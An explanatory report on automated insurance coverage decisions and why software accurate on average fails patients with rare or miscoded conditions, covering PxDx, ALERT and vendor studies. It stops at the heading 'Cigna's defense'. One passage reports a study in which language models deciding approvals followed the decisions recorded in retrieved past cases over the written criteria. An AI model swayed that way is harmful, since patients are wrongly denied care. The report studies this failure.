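# Automated health insurance coverage decisions and patients with rare or unusual conditions

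## How do health insurers decide what to cover, and where does software come in?

Health insurers in the United States may check before, during or after treatment whether a patient needs the care and whether the plan covers it. Insurers call this utilization review. Its most familiar form is prior authorization, in which the plan pays for a treatment only if the insurer approves it in advance. Insurers have used software for this work for years and are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). These tools rely on rules and patterns that fit most patients, so it is unclear how well they work for people with rare or unusual conditions.

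Most care needs no prior approval. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, surveyed its members and reported that 93 percent of medical claims and 96 percent of prescription drug claims in commercial plans are exempt. Care that does need approval tends to be for serious illness. In Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, the services that commonly need approval include hospital stays, surgery, rehabilitation, medical equipment and long-term care, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Very sick people therefore probably need prior approval far more often than AHIP's percentages suggest.

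### Who pays, and by what standard

Medicare is the federal program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. In original Medicare, the government pays for care directly and has rarely asked for prior authorization. Roughly 55 percent of eligible people now have Medicare Advantage instead, in which private insurers deliver Medicare benefits and use prior authorization extensively, as Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?* describes. But in 2026 the government began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where technology companies use AI to help review certain services in original Medicare and earn a share of the spending they prevent.

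States run Medicaid within federal rules, and either pay for care themselves or contract with private managed care plans. Most working-age Americans have insurance through an employer. Many employer plans are self-funded, meaning the employer pays for care and hires an insurer or administrator to process the claims. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that federal law generally exempts self-funded plans from state insurance law, probably including state rules on AI. People who buy their own coverage can use the Marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

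Across all these payers, most clinical decisions depend on medical necessity, a loosely defined term. Medicaid's statute and regulations do not define it. MACPAC takes it to mean that care is reasonable and needed to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness or injury, and that it falls within a benefit the program covers. Reviewers could not apply such a broad definition evenly to thousands of requests, so payers use coverage criteria, which are written rules about which patients qualify for a given treatment. Criteria for an expensive drug might require a particular diagnosis, a test result above some threshold, and a record that a cheaper drug failed. Because medical necessity is a judgment about one person, the people who write criteria have to guess in advance which kinds of patients will meet that standard, and they usually have the common kinds in mind.

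### One request from start to finish

Suppose a neurologist orders a powered wheelchair for a patient whose muscles are weakening. Clinic staff check whether the patient's plan requires prior authorization, since the rules differ between insurers. If it does, they send the insurer a form with a diagnosis code, a code for the wheelchair and some supporting notes. The diagnosis code comes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a standard list of conditions. The insurer receives less information than the neurologist has. Insurers lack direct access to the medical record and depend on summaries that non-clinical staff often prepare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026).

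At the insurer, software or clerical staff check that the request is complete and route it to a reviewer. Some insurers approve the request immediately if software finds that it meets the criteria. Otherwise, a nurse typically compares the notes with the criteria. The nurse can approve the wheelchair or ask the clinic for more documents, but often cannot deny it as medically unnecessary. A doubtful request goes to a physician who works for the insurer or a contractor. That physician, who may or may not know much about muscle disease, can approve the request, approve something less, such as a manual wheelchair, or deny it. Since January 2026, most public-sector plans have had 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven days to decide others, with some exceptions.

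Some denials involve no medical judgment. Payers issue what MACPAC calls administrative denials when the form is incomplete, the provider is outside the plan's network or the plan does not cover the service. A patient with a wrong or missing code can be denied coverage at this stage, for what looks like a paperwork reason, before anyone has considered the illness.

After a denial, the patient can ask the insurer to reconsider, which is called an internal appeal. If the insurer upholds the denial, a patient with private coverage can seek external review by an organization independent of the plan. Medicare and Medicaid have their own appeal systems. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, by the Stanford researchers Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), notes that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, so the first decision is usually final.

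Claims review happens after the patient has been treated and the provider has sent a bill. The insurer then decides whether to pay and how much. In concurrent review, the insurer decides partway through a hospital or nursing-home stay whether to keep paying. A patient who is denied prior authorization may go without treatment, and one who is denied at concurrent review has to leave or stay and risk the bill. A denied claim starts a dispute over money for care the patient has already had.

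### The kinds of software in use

The oldest tools are fixed rules that match codes. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) describes such an algorithm as a flow chart of if-then statements. A rule might approve a request that has a certain diagnosis code and a certain procedure code, and send any other request to a person. All the state agencies and Medicaid plans that MACPAC interviewed reported some automation, most often rules of this sort.

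Predictive models use patterns in past records, rather than rules written by people, to estimate an outcome, such as how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility or how likely a request is to meet the criteria.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, process free text. Insurers can use them to pull facts from faxed notes, compare a record with coverage criteria, summarize a file for a reviewer, or draft letters explaining denials. Clinics also use them to write coverage requests and appeals.

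Real systems combine rules with predictive models. One insurer described software from its vendor, Cohere, in NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report by the association of US state insurance regulators. The software turns faxes into structured data, picks out the clinical facts and feeds them to rules that can approve the request. A predictive model also compares the patient with those in earlier requests that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the care is medically necessary, and approves the request if the probability passes a set threshold.

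This is approve-only automation, in which software can approve a request but only a person can deny it. Most payers describe the same arrangement. The states and plans in MACPAC's interviews reported that their tools either approve a request or refer it to a clinician, although one state's system also issues automatic denials for administrative reasons. In an industry survey that Undark cites, every responding plan agreed that it does not use AI to deny requests on medical grounds without clinician review. These are the payers' own accounts, and MACPAC found that federal and state agencies have little independent information about when and how Medicaid plans use automation.

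### How many insurers use AI

The NAIC survey is also the most detailed count of AI use among health insurers. Sixteen states sent it to large insurers in October 2024 and asked for answers by January 2025. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 (84 percent) used AI somewhere in the business, which could mean marketing or fraud detection. The survey's definition of AI excludes fixed rules but includes ordinary regression models, as Humphreys (2025) explains in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. The 84 percent figure therefore overstates how many insurers use AI to judge coverage requests, and the other 16 percent may still automate a great deal using fixed rules.

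The counts for particular areas are more useful:

| Area | AI already in production | Planned within a year | Both, as a share of 93 insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 37% |
| Claims decisions | 31 | 10 | 44% |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 10 | 56% |

The last column matches the percentages that Mello and colleagues give for insurers "using" AI in these areas, so their figures appear to include companies that had only planned to start. The share for prior authorization drops to 19 percent when only insurers with tools in production are counted. The bottom row covers a very broad area, including wellness programs and efforts to prevent hospital readmissions.

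Of the 76 insurers that sell individual policies, 68 percent said they were using, planning to use, or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, and 12 percent said the same about reviewing them for denial. Only 29 had AI in production for approval reviews, and 4 for denial reviews. (The 29 is hard to reconcile with the 18 in the table. Perhaps some companies counted a vendor's tool in one answer and not in the other.) Of 84 insurers, 54 said none of their AI models run without human intervention, and another 27 put the share at 5 percent or less.

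A newer survey, from summer 2025, suggests wider use but had very few respondents. DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module*, part of an annual index of health care administration, reports that nearly 60 percent of medical plans use AI and that 78 percent, apparently of those users, use it to process prior authorization requests. The percentages all match fractions of nine, so the 78 percent is probably seven plans out of nine.

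### The case for automation

Insurers expect automation to make decisions faster and more consistent and to reduce unnecessary care. The evidence is clearest for speed. Most requests are approved (more than 93 percent in Medicare Advantage from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy), so a tool that identifies the obvious approvals could spare most patients a wait. Vendors report a median approval time of 29 seconds in some cases, according to MACPAC. The industry wants to issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time by 2027, according to *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits' — and what's next* in Becker's Payer Issues.

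One argument for automation is that a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, while human reviewers tire and disagree. Reviewers also make mistakes. Mello and colleagues point to evidence that many denials were wrong before insurers began using AI, whether people or older algorithms made them. But consistency is less useful to a patient whom the rule does not fit, because that patient gets the same wrong answer every time.

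Prior authorization is also meant to reduce wasteful spending, which estimates put at $600 billion to more than $1.9 trillion a year in US health care. AHIP presents it as a check on patient safety as well. Some studies have found that prior authorization lowers costs without reducing quality, while others have raised concerns that it harms patients. There is very little evidence on whether AI improves the process. MACPAC reports that no study has compared denials, or wrongful denials, with and without automation, and Michelle Mello has said that insurers "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims."

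Software could also help patients with unusual conditions. Payers told MACPAC that if software clears routine requests, nurses and physicians have more time for complicated ones, and Mello and colleagues accept this as a real possibility. This works only if the software can tell which requests are complicated and insurers keep the reviewers whose time it frees.

### Which patients count as unusual

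US law generally treats a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. A condition can also be new, so that doctors have begun to recognize it but codes, criteria and past records do not yet reflect it. Some patients have a familiar illness that takes an unfamiliar course, such as a stroke from which they recover far more slowly than most people. Others have a combination of illnesses that seldom occur together. Still others have an ordinary condition that is miscoded, meaning that the diagnosis code on the request does not describe it correctly. A new or very rare disease may have no suitable code.

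An atypical patient is anyone whose condition, combination of conditions or course of illness is uncommon in the data or rules behind a decision. These patients make up the tail of the distribution, which consists of many kinds of case that are each uncommon, while a few common kinds account for most requests. Whether a case is hard depends on the request as well as the patient. If someone with a rare muscle disease needs a cast for a broken wrist, the decision is easy, but it may not be if the same person asks for a powered wheelchair.

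It is unclear whether insurers check their tools on patients with rare or unusual conditions. Of the 84 companies that answered the NAIC's questions about testing, 63 said they test their algorithms' results for bias. Humphreys describes comparisons by race and ethnicity, but none by how common the patient's condition is.

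## Why can software that is accurate on average fail unusual patients?

A high average accuracy can hide a high error rate among patients with rare conditions. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 coverage requests, of which 1,000 concern rare conditions. Its software decides wrongly in 2 percent of the common cases and 30 percent of the rare ones. That makes 2,280 errors, so the insurer can truthfully report that the software is 97.7 percent accurate. Patients with rare conditions account for 1 percent of the requests but 13 percent of the errors.

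An insurer that tracks only overall accuracy could also make decisions worse for patients with rare conditions without noticing. In the table below, an update lowers the error rate on common cases to 1.5 percent and doubles the rate on rare ones, yet overall accuracy rises to 97.9 percent.

| | Requests | Errors before the update | Errors after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 99,000 | 1,980 (2%) | 1,485 (1.5%) |
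| Rare conditions | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 600 (60%) |
| All | 100,000 | 2,280 (2.3%) | 2,085 (2.1%) |

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) measured gaps of this kind in a model they trained to detect enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model was right on 87 percent of about 22,000 test images. When they used clustering software to sort the images into 15 groups with similar features, accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent across the groups. In one group, made up largely of heavier men, the model was right 89 percent of the time but found only about 10 percent of the enlarged hearts. Most people in that group had normal hearts, so a model that labeled nearly every image "normal" was still usually right.

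When Bissoto and colleagues sorted the same images by sex, age, race and other recorded traits, the gaps in accuracy were smaller. An insurer that compares error rates only by race or sex could therefore miss the patients for whom its software works worst. The X-ray groups were not rare diseases, though, and the study does not show how large the gaps are in coverage decisions.

### Learning from a handful of patients

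Predictive models learn from examples, and rare diseases supply few of them. In a database of six million patients, a disease that affects 1 person in 100,000 appears about 60 times. Suppose a model has to predict how many days these patients will need in a nursing facility, and that their stays vary with a standard deviation of 15 days. The uncertainty in an average, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients:

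- With 6,000 patients, 15 / √6,000 ≈ 0.2 days
- With 60 patients, 15 / √60 ≈ 2 days
- With 4 patients, 15 / √4 = 7.5 days

An uncertainty of two days may be tolerable. But few of the 60 patients will have gone to a nursing facility, and fewer still will share a new patient's age and other illnesses. If only four patients are comparable, the estimate could easily be two weeks off the true average.

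When there is too little data on patients with a rare condition, developers often let a model also use data from similar patients with common conditions. This makes the prediction steadier but pulls it toward what the common patients need. If someone with a rare muscle disease breaks a hip, the model may predict the recovery time of a typical hip-fracture patient. The muscle disease probably affects recovery a lot, and if it does, the prediction is likely to be wrong.

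In several recent tests, medical AI performed worse on rarer diseases. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, a competition to identify diseases on chest X-rays, the rarer the disease, the worse every team did. *Integrating Electronic Health Records and Large Language Models*, which compares methods of predicting disease from hospital records, reports that all of them did substantially better on the most common fifth of diseases than on the rest.

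Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, found a steeper drop in diagnostic accuracy. They gave language models the clinical findings of 2,000 patients whose diagnoses doctors had confirmed. Eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers ranked the right disease first for about 40 percent of patients when the disease affected at least 1 person in 100,000. For rarer diseases, none of the eight exceeded 4.6 percent. Much larger DeepSeek models reached 15.8 to 22.4 percent on those diseases, and the study did not include the strongest commercial models. Some of the gap between rarer and more common diseases comes from diseases with many patients in the sample, and it shrinks to between twofold and sixfold if each disease counts equally.

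Other results go the opposite way. The model in *EveryQuery* (2026), which predicts medical events from health records, is better at identifying which patients will have an event when the event is rarer. But a rare event can happen to a patient with a common disease. In *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, nine of ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in a set of radiology teaching cases. Teachers tend to choose cases in which the disease is easy to recognize once you know the signs. So rarity alone does not make a case hard, and a rare disease with a distinctive test result may be easier for software than a common disease with vague symptoms.

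A shortage of patients also makes failures hard to detect. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two types of predictive model across groups of patients. Only 57 of the 156 groups had enough patients for an adequate comparison.

A vendor's study of its own prior authorization software has the same problem. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real requests. The two disagreed about 6 percent of the time, with little difference by sex, age or type of insurance. Only 920 files recorded the patient's race, too few for a firm conclusion. The study left out patients aged 21 and under because there were few of them, although many rare diseases begin in childhood.

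Selvaraj and colleagues did not analyze rare conditions, and they would have struggled to. If 1 percent of their requests had concerned rare conditions, they would have had about 72 cases. Even if the software did as well on those as on the others, the margin of error would have been about 5.5 percentage points, more than the 5 points they treated as the smallest difference that matters.

### A correct average can be a bad limit

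Suppose a model has plenty of examples and predicts the average stay exactly. If patients' needs fall evenly on either side of the prediction, an insurer that stops paying on the predicted day stops too early for half of them. With a bell-shaped spread and the same standard deviation of 15 days, the insurer would have to pay for 19 days beyond the prediction to cover what 90 percent of patients need.

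In practice, a few patients usually stay for a very long time and raise the average, so fewer than half stay past the predicted day, but some of them stay weeks longer. Patients who recover slowly bear most of the harm. If a group needs, on average, 15 days more than the model predicts, the cut-off comes too early for about 84 percent of them.

The same prediction could be useful for planning beds or deciding when to check on a patient, but it can harm patients when an insurer treats it as a limit on coverage. Patients allege roughly this in lawsuits over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients will stay in nursing facilities.

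Something similar can happen with diagnoses. Statisticians call a model calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, on average, to the patients who receive them. This is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a model that predicts the population average for every patient is perfectly calibrated, as Humpherys and Jones (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*.

Humpherys and Jones illustrate the danger with a hypothetical patient who has chest discomfort. Software estimates a 52 percent chance of a stomach or esophageal problem such as reflux, and an 18 percent chance of muscle pain. The other 30 percent covers three dangerous causes: acute coronary syndrome (18 percent), a clot in the lung (8 percent) and a tear in the aorta (4 percent). To find the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, they multiply the probability of each cause by the risk it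 carries and add the results. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 such patients.

| Cause | Patients with this cause | Risk of death or cardiac arrest | Expected deaths and cardiac arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach or esophageal problem | 520 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle pain | 180 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 180 | 15% | 27 |
| Clot in the lung | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Tear in the aorta | 40 | 50% | 20 |
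| All | 1,000 | 5.57% | 55.7 |

The patient's overall risk is 5.57 percent. If the insurer covers a scan whenever the risk is at least 2 percent, it should approve this one. But if the decision is based only on the most likely diagnosis, reflux, the software uses the 0.1 percent risk for people known to have reflux and denies the scan, even though all its probabilities are correct.

This matters a great deal for rare conditions because a rare disease is seldom the most likely explanation for a common symptom. In the example, the tear in the aorta has only a 4 percent probability but accounts for more than a third of the expected deaths and cardiac arrests. A system that reports only the most likely diagnosis will discard most rare diseases before anyone considers coverage.

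### New diseases and new treatments

A model trained on old medical records can misjudge patients who receive new treatments. Spinal muscular atrophy, a rare inherited disease that weakens the muscles, had no approved drug in the United States until December 2016. A model trained on earlier records would have reflected how the disease progressed without treatment, and might have predicted that intensive rehabilitation would not help a child who was benefiting from the new drug.

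Written criteria can also become outdated. A rule that patients must try an older drug first stays in force until someone rewrites it, even if specialists have stopped using that drug. Mello and colleagues warn that a model's training data may not reflect recent changes in coverage policy, so the model could keep applying a rule that the insurer has dropped.

An insurer can edit a fixed rule in a day or give a language model the new policy to read, but updating a predictive model requires outcome data from patients who have had the new treatment. For a rare disease, that data may take years to accumulate. Only about 60 of the six million people in the earlier example have the disease, and perhaps a handful of them would receive a new drug in its first year.

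A model can also go wrong when it is used in a place with a different mix of patients. Humpherys and Jones give the example of a breast-imaging model built where 10 percent of images belong in the more suspicious of two categories. The model gives one image a 30 percent chance of belonging in that category. In a clinic where 40 percent of images belong there, the correct figure for the same image is 72 percent. Patients at centers that specialize in rare diseases probably differ from an insurer's general membership at least as much.

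### Learning from past denials

An insurer needs examples of right and wrong answers to train software to judge medical necessity, and the easiest to get are its own past decisions. Cohere's model, for instance, relies on clinicians' earlier reviews. Suppose the clinicians behind such a model wrongly denied 30 percent of requests for a rare condition. A model that reproduced their decisions perfectly would score 100 percent when tested against those decisions, but it would wrongly deny the same 30 percent of requests.

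Patients appeal few denials, so most wrongful denials stay on file and look the same as correct ones. Mello and colleagues argue that training software on these files entrenches past errors. They see a similar risk in tools that predict whether a denial would hold up on appeal, because those predictions depend on the insurer's past behavior. They don't measure how often either problem occurs in health insurance.

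Research on other kinds of decisions suggests the concern is realistic. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) added simulated bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to mortgage application data. A model trained on the altered decisions repeated the bias, even without data on the applicants' ethnicity. Whether a particular model does this depends on its data and design. By the same logic, health insurance software would not need a field marked "rare disease" to copy past denials, because an unusual drug or combination of codes could reveal the condition.

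Language models can repeat past mistakes they were never trained on. Some systems retrieve similar past cases and show them to the model alongside the written policy. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this on 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like. They showed models each request with three nearly identical past cases and changed only the decisions recorded for those cases. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate rose by 39 percentage points when the recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve." Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong, and that it should decide by the written criteria, cut the effect to about 22 points. Four of the seven models tested followed the recorded decisions, but the largest Claude and GPT models did not.

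In the study, the labels had little or no effect on DeepSeek when the past cases were variants of another request chosen at random. But when a keyword search picked the closest matches from a file that held no near-copies of the request, changing the labels still moved approvals by 25 points. A patient with a rare condition who resembles nobody on file may therefore be less exposed to copied errors, but is not safe from them. Many people with chronic rare diseases must also request the same drug every year, so the closest match on file could be their own earlier denial.

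### When being unusual counts as a warning sign

Some systems look for unusual patients on purpose. Optum, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages its mental health coverage, used a program called ALERT to find people who seemed to be getting too much therapy. The name stood for Algorithms for Effective Reporting and Treatment, according to UnitedHealthcare's *NYAG and United Behavioral Health Outpatient Services Settlement Information*. ProPublica (2024) reported that ALERT was originally meant to identify patients at risk of suicide or substance use. The company later used it to find overuse, and it flagged up to 15 percent of patients receiving outpatient care.

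The Labor Department explained how ALERT worked in written answers that it and CMS (2024) gave to ProPublica. The program had more than 50 algorithms, four of which identified outliers by the frequency of visits alone. One trigger was 21 visits in six months, which is less than one a week. When the software flagged a patient, a care advocate, who was a licensed clinician, contacted the therapist. If the advocate judged that the care exceeded the company's medical necessity guidelines and the therapist would not agree to change it, a doctoral-level reviewer decided whether coverage should continue.

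An insurer cannot tell from a visit count whether a patient is getting needless therapy or is severely ill, since both kinds of patient come often. The human reviewers should have told them apart, but regulators alleged that the company pressed care advocates to change the treatment or refer the therapist for further review in 20 percent of their cases. ProPublica reports that those further reviews tended to last less than 12 minutes.

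New York and federal investigators found that United denied claims for more than 34,000 therapy sessions in New York from 2013 through 2020. The company denied the allegations and settled in 2021. The US Department of Labor's *United Behavioral Health, United Healthcare Insurance Co. plans to pay $15.6M* shows that the settlement also covered a separate dispute about low reimbursement, so the amount does not measure the harm ALERT did.

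The case was about whether United restricted mental health care more tightly than physical care, which federal law forbids. ProPublica notes that the regulators' court filings did not specifically address whether the denials met medical guidelines, so the case also doesn't show how many of them were medically wrong.

Optum told ProPublica that it had discontinued ALERT and that its newer program is separate. The newer program flags up to 10 percent of cases, and Optum says that one type of review under it is voluntary and does not lead to denials. An Oklahoma therapist described calls in 2024 about two patients with dissociative identity disorder who both needed therapy twice a week. The reviewers pressed her for a date when treatment would end.

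Insurers can reasonably look at outliers, because extreme billing can be a sign of fraud. But a rule that flags the heaviest users of care will always find some, even if every visit was necessary, and many of them will be the sickest patients. Insurers could use the same flag to offer patients more help, which is closer to ALERT's original purpose.

### Human reviewers see few rare cases too

A human reviewer might do no better than software on requests involving rare conditions. A reviewer who decides 5,000 requests a year would see a condition that accounts for 1 request in 100,000 about once every 20 years. A 30 percent error rate on rare cases is therefore an argument against software only if human reviewers make fewer errors. On 1,000 such requests, the software would make 100 fewer errors than reviewers who got 40 percent wrong, but 150 more than reviewers who got 15 percent wrong.

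A fair comparison would also separate the kinds of error. Anterior's software either recommends approval or refers the request to a person, and its 6 percent error rate combines approvals that the nurses would not have given with referrals that they thought unnecessary. A wrongful denial may deprive a patient of treatment, whereas an unnecessary referral may delay it by a few days. When software can only approve or refer requests, wrongful denials depend on how well people handle the referred cases, so an insurer needs to know the error rate of the whole process.

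Past decisions cannot be the standard for measuring accuracy. Selvaraj and colleagues counted the nurses' decisions as correct, so their comparison could not reveal any errors by the nurses. It would be better to have specialists in the relevant diseases judge a set of requests without seeing the earlier decisions, and then count the mistakes that the software and the reviewers made. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review of diagnostic studies, recommends that researchers report results by how common each disease is, and insurers could do the same. Insurers would have to select rare cases deliberately, because a random sample of 1,000 requests from the example at the start would contain only about ten.

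## What happens when a condition has no diagnosis code, or the wrong one?

Most coverage software works from a diagnosis code rather than a description of the illness. Many rare diseases have no precise code. If a patient's code is wrong or too broad, the software can reach the wrong decision even when it applies its rules correctly.

### From a diagnosis to a code

After a visit, a doctor, a professional coder or software turns the diagnosis into one of the more than 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, the US version of the ICD's tenth edition. The ICD grew out of lists for counting causes of death, so its designers gave separate codes mainly to conditions common enough to count. They put much of the rest into catch-all codes labeled "other specified." Many rare genetic syndromes, for instance, share code Q87.89, "other specified congenital malformation syndromes." A rule that receives only this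 code cannot identify the patient's syndrome.

Other rare diseases share a code with related conditions. Hereditary angioedema, which causes sudden and sometimes fatal swelling, falls under a code for defects in the complement system, a part of the immune system. An insurer that covers a drug only for hereditary angioedema has to check more than the code to find out who qualifies.

Patients who don't have a diagnosis yet are in a harder position. Under US coding rules for outpatient visits, doctors are not supposed to code a disease they only suspect, so they code the symptoms instead. People with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis, and until then a doctor who orders a test for a rare disease may have to justify it with a code for a symptom that millions of other patients share, such as fatigue or joint pain.

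New codes are also slow to be introduced. Postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), in which the heart races when a person stands up, is not rare, but it had no US code of its own until October 2022. Before then, doctors often used a code for "other specified cardiac arrhythmias." A predictive model trained on records from those years would have trouble distinguishing patients with POTS from those with heart rhythm disorders.

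Orphanet, a European reference database, lists more than 6,000 rare diseases and gives each one its own ORPHAcode. The international version of ICD-10 has specific codes for only about 500 of them. The US version is more detailed, but most rare diseases still lack their own code. ICD-11, which took effect internationally in 2022, includes about 5,500 rare diseases, though many still share a code in the shorter list that countries use for statistics.

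American clinics and insurers have not switched to ICD-11 for billing. Since 2023, Germany has required hospitals to record ORPHAcodes for inpatients with rare diseases. A US insurer could not easily do the same on its own, because clinics send ICD codes with their bills.

### When the code is wrong

Even when a suitable code exists, the insurer may not receive it. A clerk may pick a neighboring code, or a doctor may leave an early guess in the record after tests have ruled it out.

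Errors can also arise inside the insurance company. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, told Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her...*, that files from Cigna nurses in the Philippines sometimes named the wrong patient, body part or disease. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. This is one doctor's account of human errors, and it doesn't establish how common they were.

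Insurers' records don't reliably show how often people with rare diseases are miscoded, because a wrong code looks as valid as a right one. Researchers have to compare the codes with medical charts. If a disease has no code of its own, they can't search by code for the patients whose charts they need.

### How well does software assign rare codes?

Software that reads doctors' notes and assigns codes could reduce clerical mistakes, but it tends to do worse on codes that were rare in its training data. Developers usually measure its performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that the software found). The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

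The F1 score depends heavily on how developers average it. Micro-averaged F1 pools all the code assignments, so common codes dominate. Macro-averaged F1 averages the scores of the individual codes, so a code with ten patients counts as much as one with a thousand. The table gives an invented example with two codes.

| | Patients with the condition | Found | Missed | Wrongly assigned | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
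| Common code | 990 | 891 | 99 | 99 | 0.90 |
| Rare code | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Micro-average | | | | | 0.90 |
| Macro-average | | | | | 0.53 |

A vendor that reports only the micro-average could advertise a score of 0.90 for software that misses nine out of ten patients with the rare condition.

In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) retrained several coding models on records from a Boston hospital, and all of them struggled with rare codes. On ICD-10 codes, the best model had a micro-averaged F1 of nearly 0.6, but its macro-averaged F1, which gives rare and common codes equal weight, was just over 0.2. They also found that earlier studies had calculated the macro-average in a way that roughly halved it, so older papers exaggerate the problem.

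These models are several years old, and current language models may do considerably better. Some rare codes also describe freak accidents rather than rare diseases. But even a perfect coding system can only assign codes that exist. If a disease belongs under "other specified," the software will correctly assign that code, and the insurer still won't know what the patient has.

### How Cigna's PxDx turns codes into denials

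The best-documented example of an insurer denying claims by matching codes is Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." Cigna has used it for more than a decade to review bills for treatment that patients have already received. The process has four steps:

1. The provider sends a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
2. Software looks up the diagnoses that Cigna accepts for that procedure.
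3. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign off on a denial.

The dispute over PxDx is mostly about how much the doctor does in the last step.

Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who helped create the system, explained its purpose to ProPublica, which investigated PxDx in 2023 with the news organization The Capitol Forum. Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and a medical director can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. The tests in question cost about as much. Denying a $350 test after a $300 review saves an insurer at most $50, and the insurer loses money if the reviewer approves the test, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay these bills without checking them. Once software made denials almost free, Cigna could refuse claims it had previously paid.

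### A justified test with an unlisted diagnosis

Suppose a woman faints whenever she stands up. Her neurologist suspects a rare autoimmune disease of the nerves that control heart rate and sweating, and orders autonomic nervous system testing, which measures how well those nerves work. The test takes about an hour and helps confirm the disease.

The disease has no code of its own, so the clinic bills for the test under "other disorders of autonomic nervous system." The insurer covers this test for diabetic nerve damage and a few better-known diseases, but not for the catch-all code. The software finds no match, and the insurer refuses to pay. The doctor was right to order the test, the clinic chose the right code, and the software applied its rule correctly.

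The people who write the list can't easily fix this. Suppose 1,000 patients a year have the test under the catch-all code, and only 100 of them need it. If the list includes the code, the insurer pays for 900 unnecessary tests. If the list omits it, the software's decisions are correct for 90 percent of patients but wrong for all 100 who need the test. To tell the two groups apart, someone has to read more than the code.

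Appeals would correct few of these errors. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, according to ProPublica. If patients who needed the test appealed at that rate and always won, only 5 in 100 would get their money.

Cigna says in an online fact sheet about PxDx that a provider can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. That works well when the clinic has entered the wrong code, but in this example the clinic has already used the most accurate code available. If it instead chose a listed code that describes the patient less accurately, the software would approve the bill. But she would then have a misleading diagnosis on her insurance record, which could affect later decisions about her care.

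### What ProPublica found

The documents ProPublica obtained suggest that Cigna's doctors spent very little time on each case. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same two months, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," and others said they did not see patient records.

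ProPublica also described how Cigna added autonomic nervous system testing to PxDx. Until 2014, Cigna paid for this test regardless of the diagnosis, without opening the patient's file. In a company presentation, Cigna estimated that reviewing the test through PxDx would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna went ahead even though it had acknowledged in the presentation that patients might pay more out of pocket and would have "a negative customer experience."

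Doctors use this test to look for nerve damage from diabetes and various autoimmune diseases, some of them rare, so a short list of accepted diagnoses could easily leave out someone who needs the test. But some of the tests Cigna had been paying for were presumably unnecessary. ProPublica did not report which diagnoses Cigna accepted or how many of the expected denials would have been wrong.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna wrongly denied the claim using PxDx. When he appealed, a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show a previous deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. Seven months after the blood test, an external reviewer decided the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

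The diagnosis that would justify a test may depend on the test's result. This can happen with a common condition such as vitamin D deficiency, and patients with rare diseases often face the same problem. Cigna's first internal review didn't solve it for one patient, even though a doctor had by then looked at his records.

### Cigna's defense

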